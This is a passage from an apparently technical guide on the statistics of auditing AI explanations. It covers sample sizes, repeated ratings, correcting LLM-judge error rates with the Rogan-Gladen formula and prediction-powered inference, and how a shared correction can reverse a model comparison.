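The interval runs from 50% to 69%, so the system might be much better than its baseline or hardly better at all. Very low unexplained fractions are uncertain too. An auditor who finds one unexplained answer in 100, as in the clinical-trial study, can't rule out a true rate of 5%.

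Before collecting any data, an evaluator can work out how many comparisons a study needs. Its power is the chance that it will detect a difference of a given size. To detect a true win rate p against 50%, with 80% power and a 5% risk of a false positive, the number of independent comparisons is about

n = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
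|---|---|
| 60% | about 190 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 52% | about 4,900 |

These figures assume that every comparison has a winner. In the LogiQA comparison described earlier, 54% of pairs were ties. At that rate, getting 780 decisive verdicts would take about 1,700 comparisons. Many of the studies above were too small to detect a five-point advantage.

### Several ratings of one explanation

If five people each judge the same 20 explanations, the evaluator has 100 judgments but still only 20 explanations. Once four people have passed an explanation, a fifth pass is unsurprising and adds little. The design effect measures this loss:

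design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of ratings per item and r is the correlation between two ratings of the same item. With m = 5 and r = 0.4, the design effect is 2.6, so the 100 judgments carry about as much information as 100 / 2.6 = 38 independent ones. If 60 of them favour the new system, the interval is roughly 44% to 74% instead of 50% to 69%.

More raters can't fully make up for a shortage of explanations. With 20 explanations and r = 0.4, even an unlimited number of raters would give only as much information as 20 / 0.4 = 50 independent judgments. If every judgment costs the same, it is better to have 100 explanations judged once each than 20 judged five times each. The evaluator should still divide the explanations among several people, because a single lenient rater would shift the whole result. Two people should judge some of the same explanations so that the evaluator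 can measure agreement.

Extra raters make more sense if each item is expensive to prepare, for example because an expert has to write a reference solution. If preparing an item costs c and each rating costs d, the best number of ratings per item is about √((c/d) × (1 − r)/r). If r = 0.4 and preparing an item costs six times as much as a rating, the formula gives three ratings per item.

Repeated model responses cause the same problem on a larger scale. The 17,280 test responses in RGDT-Bench come from 76 groups of related cases, about 227 responses per group. If responses in a group correlated at only 0.1 (an invented figure), all 17,280 would provide about as much information as 730 independent responses. Zhao and colleagues account for this with a bootstrap that repeatedly draws whole groups at random and recalculates the result. The loss can be small, as it was for the 360 responses that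 people reviewed. The bootstrap interval for agreement was 79.9% to 88.1%, barely wider than the 80.4% to 88.0% one would get by treating those responses as independent.

Running a judge several times on the same pair isn't a substitute for new pairs, but it shows variation in the judge's verdicts that a single stored verdict per pair would miss. In one check in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), the judge's chance of picking a given answer was between 20% and 80% for 43% of pairs.

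### Correcting for a judge's errors

Suppose a judge flags 15% of answers as unexplained. Its sensitivity is the share of truly unexplained answers that it flags, which is the detection rate used earlier. Its specificity is the share of explained answers that it correctly leaves alone, or one minus the false-alarm rate. The flagged answers include real cases and false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

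Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model judges. With a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.95, the corrected rate is 0.10 / 0.55, or about 18%. If 182 of 1,000 answers are unexplained, the judge correctly flags about 109 of them and wrongly flags about 41 of the other 818, for a total of 150, or 15%.

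In this example the raw figure is too low because the judge misses unexplained answers more often than it wrongly flags explained ones. If the true rate were below about 11%, the false alarms would outnumber the misses and the raw figure would be too high. A judge can therefore make good systems look worse than they are and bad systems look better.

The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags explained and unexplained answers equally often. The correction divides any error in the observed rate by J, so it is nearly useless with a weak judge. On correct answers in RGDT-Bench, Llama-3.1-70B flagged 10.8% of incomplete warrants and 2.0% of complete ones, which gives a J of about 0.09. An error of one percentage point in its flagged rate would become 11 points after correction.

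Evaluators also have to estimate the sensitivity and specificity, usually from a calibration set, which is a collection of answers that both people and the judge have assessed. Lee and colleagues add this uncertainty to the ordinary sampling error:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

Here p is the observed rate, θ the corrected rate, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity. The judge assessed n answers, and the calibration set contains m₁ unexplained and m₀ explained ones. The example gives these intervals:

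| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rate from 1,000 model verdicts | 15% | 13% to 17% |
| Corrected, with both error rates known exactly | 18% | 14% to 22% |
| Corrected, with error rates from 100 + 100 calibration answers | 18% | 10% to 26% |
| The same, with unlimited model verdicts | 18% | 11% to 25% |
| 200 randomly chosen answers checked by people, no judge | 18% | 13% to 24% |

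The raw rate has the narrowest interval, but that interval doesn't contain the true rate. Running the judge on more answers barely narrows the corrected estimate's interval, since most of the uncertainty comes from the calibration set. Uncertainty about specificity contributes the most because most answers are explained. Lee and colleagues' method for dividing the calibration labels would use about two explained answers for every unexplained one, but this would narrow the interval by less than a percentage point.

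People could also have checked 200 random answers directly and obtained a narrower interval without any judge. Lee and colleagues calculated that, even in the most favourable case, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers has to be right at least 85% of the time before the corrected estimate beats using the same number of human labels directly. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

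The formula also works for win rates if sensitivity is defined as how often the judge picks the new system when people do, and specificity as how often it picks the baseline when people do. In Lee and colleagues' test on six older chatbots, the formula removed most of the bias from GPT-4.1-mini's win rates. But when a tenth of the human-labelled pairs were used for calibration, the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, so the test would have detected few of the smaller differences between models.

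### An illustrative correction of RGDT-Bench

The human review of RGDT-Bench's labels gives a rough idea of how much the program's errors matter. The program labelled 59.8% of correct answers as having complete warrants, which leaves the gap of 40.2%. Reviewers agreed with 92.7% of its "complete" labels (its precision), and it found 78.5% of the warrants they considered complete (its recall).

Precision and recall need a slightly different formula. The warrants that both the program and the reviewers consider complete can be counted in two ways, as labelled share × precision or as true share × recall. Therefore

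true share complete = 0.598 × 0.927 / 0.785 = 0.706

and the corrected gap would be about 29%. Restricting the calculation to correct answers causes no difficulty in itself, because a warrant can be complete only if the answer is correct. Precision and recall would be the same if the reviewers had looked only at correct answers.

The choice of responses is a bigger problem. The reviewers took responses from predefined groups (strata) rather than drawing a simple random sample. Contract cases, for example, made up 45% of the sample but count for 37.5% of the published gap. If the strata also depended on the program's labels, the recall figure could be misleading. Reviewing more of the responses labelled incomplete turns up more complete warrants that the program missed, which lowers the measured recall even if the program is no worse.

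The published percentages imply that reviewers found about 44 complete warrants among the roughly 185 responses that the program had labelled incomplete. The number of correct answers among those 185 isn't reported. If all of them were correct, 24% of the apparent gaps would be labelling errors and the corrected gap would be 35%. If only 100 were correct, 44% of the apparent gaps would be labelling errors and the corrected gap would be 27%.

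The program's error rates could also differ between models. Applying the same precision and recall to each one would cut the gap from 24.8% to 11% for Qwen3.5 27B, but only from 76.7% to 72% for the smallest DeepSeek model. The 29% therefore only illustrates how much labelling errors could matter, and quoting it as a new result would be a mistake. It also keeps the benchmark's strict definition of completeness, so it still isn't the share of answers left unexplained.

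### Combining model and human verdicts

In the worked example, the 200 human verdicts were more informative than the corrected judge, but the evaluator can use both. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives a method for combining a small set of trusted labels with a large set of predictions. The method requires no assumptions about how the predictions were made, and better predictions give narrower confidence intervals.

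In an audit, people check a random sample of answers and the judge assesses both these and many others. The estimate is

people's rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the other answers − judge's rate on the sample)

Suppose people find 35 of 200 answers unexplained (17.5%), while the judge flags 28 of them (14%) and 15% of 1,000 others. The judge's lower rate in the sample suggests that it happened to contain slightly fewer unexplained answers than usual, so the method raises the human estimate. The original version sets λ = 1, which gives 18.5%. *PPI++* (2023) chooses λ from the data to make the interval as narrow as possible. For the judge in the worked example, λ would be about 0.53, which gives 18.0%.

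The judge's bias doesn't carry over into the estimate, because a judge that flags too few answers does so both in the sample and outside it. With the error rates from the example, the tuned method would give an interval of about 14% to 23%, compared with 13% to 24% from the human verdicts alone. This gain is small, and with λ = 1 there would be almost none.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan and Gladen's correction in large samples. Lee and colleagues still prefer the older correction because it works when the calibration and test sets have different shares of unexplained answers, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Prediction-powered inference can be biased when the shares differ, but it is the safer choice if people can check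 a random sample of the answers being evaluated. An evaluator whose only labels come from an earlier project has to assume that the judge's error rates haven't changed.

That assumption can be risky. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) used model judges to estimate the share of wrong labels in part of an image benchmark. Correcting the same verdicts with error rates measured on four other sets of images gave estimates from 42% to 87%. With error rates measured against human labels, the estimate was 48%.

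### How many human labels a judge can save

Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, prediction-powered inference can reduce the number of human verdicts needed by at most a fraction equal to the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. In the worked example the squared correlation is 0.35, so about 130 human verdicts combined with the judge's would be as informative as 200 human verdicts alone.

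Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that if a judge is no better than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method of correcting for the judge's errors can save more than half of the human labels. More exactly, suppose a share b of the model's answers are good and the judge is right in a share a of cases. If a is at least 50% but no higher than b, the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels can't exceed 0.5.

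A judge that passed every answer would be right in a fraction b of cases, so the limit applies to any judge that is no more accurate than that. For example, suppose 90 of 100 answers are explained, and a judge flags all ten unexplained answers along with ten explained ones. It is right 90% of the time, the same as a judge that passes everything. Its verdicts are still informative, with a squared correlation of 0.44, but they can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most 44%.

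This is discouraging for audits of good systems. If a system explains 98% of its answers, a judge has to be right more than 98% of the time for the limit not to apply. Even then, the judge may still not save much. In the worked example, the limit doesn't apply because the judge is right 89% of the time about a system that explains 82% of its answers, but the judge saves only 35%.

Dorner and colleagues found the same in practice. On a multiple-choice test and a set of chatbot comparisons, using a judge could reduce the number of ground-truth labels needed by less than half, except when the strongest models of 2024 judged a much weaker one. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little. The researchers expect larger reductions where judging is much easier than answering, or where there is plenty of data to train a specialised judge. Checking whether a cited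 page supports a claim might be such a task, but nobody has calculated the reduction for the audits described earlier.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that an automatic judge's usefulness for comparing two systems depends on how well the differences between its scores for the two systems correlate with the differences between human scores. If people prefer the first system's text by a wide margin on some questions, the automatic scores should differ more on those questions too. A squared correlation of 0.4 would save about 40% of the human labels. The paper covers machine translation, but the formula is general. High scores for both systems are therefore weak evidence that a judge is useful for comparing them.

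### Corrections that reverse a comparison

Using one correction for two systems halves the labelling, but it can bias the comparison if the judge's error rates differ between them. Suppose two systems each leave 18% of answers unexplained, but the second writes more persuasively, so the judge catches only 40% of its unexplained answers instead of 60%. The judge will flag about 11% of the second system's answers, and the correction based on the first system will turn that into 12%. The second system will seem clearly better grounded only because the judge misses more of its unexplained answers.

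Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case in real data. On multiple-choice biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. When Mistral Large judged the answers, its J was 0.38 for Qwen's but only 0.09 for Gemma's.

| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17 to −8 |
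| One correction for both models | −33.0 points | −49 to −19 |
| A separate correction for each | −0.2 points | −64 to +53 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | +14.9 points | +6 to +24 |

The shared correction made the estimate worse and put the wrong model clearly ahead. Separate corrections avoided that false confidence, but their interval was too wide to be useful. Only prediction-powered inference, which also used separate labels for each model, gave the difference the correct sign, but its interval did not contain the true difference.

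Fiedler advises measuring J separately for each system and reporting the difference with an interval. A clear difference is a reason not to use one correction for both systems, but a shared correction can still mislead when no clear difference is found. On mathematics questions, the two models were practically tied and the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie.

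A report should therefore state whether its figures are raw or corrected, where the calibration labels came from, and how many there were. Fiedler also recommends giving intervals for the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and saying which sources of variation the main interval includes. If J is low, the report should make a weaker claim, and should not try several corrections and keep the most favourable.

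### Errors that remain after correction

All these methods adjust the model's verdicts to match the reference labels, so they keep any errors in those labels. In the recommender study, people gave invented reasons higher ratings than real ones. A judge corrected to match those people would also rate invented reasons higher on average, with a narrower interval. If raters disagree about whether one unsupported remark should fail an explanation, a correction only makes the judge's verdicts consistent with whichever rule was used for the calibration labels.

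A corrected average can also hide uneven errors. A judge might catch nearly all false reasons but almost no missing exceptions, and the overall figure could still be right, but the same correction would give a wrong figure for a new set of cases with more exceptions. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes estimating error rates separately for different groups of outputs, which helps if the evaluator knows which groups matter and has enough labels for each. A correction also applies only to the total. In the worked example, the evaluator learns that about 18% of answers are unexplained, but the formula can't identify the 73 of those 182 answers that the judge missed or the 41 others it wrongly flagged.

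Nor can a correction make up for a test that contains only easy cases, or for a weak baseline.
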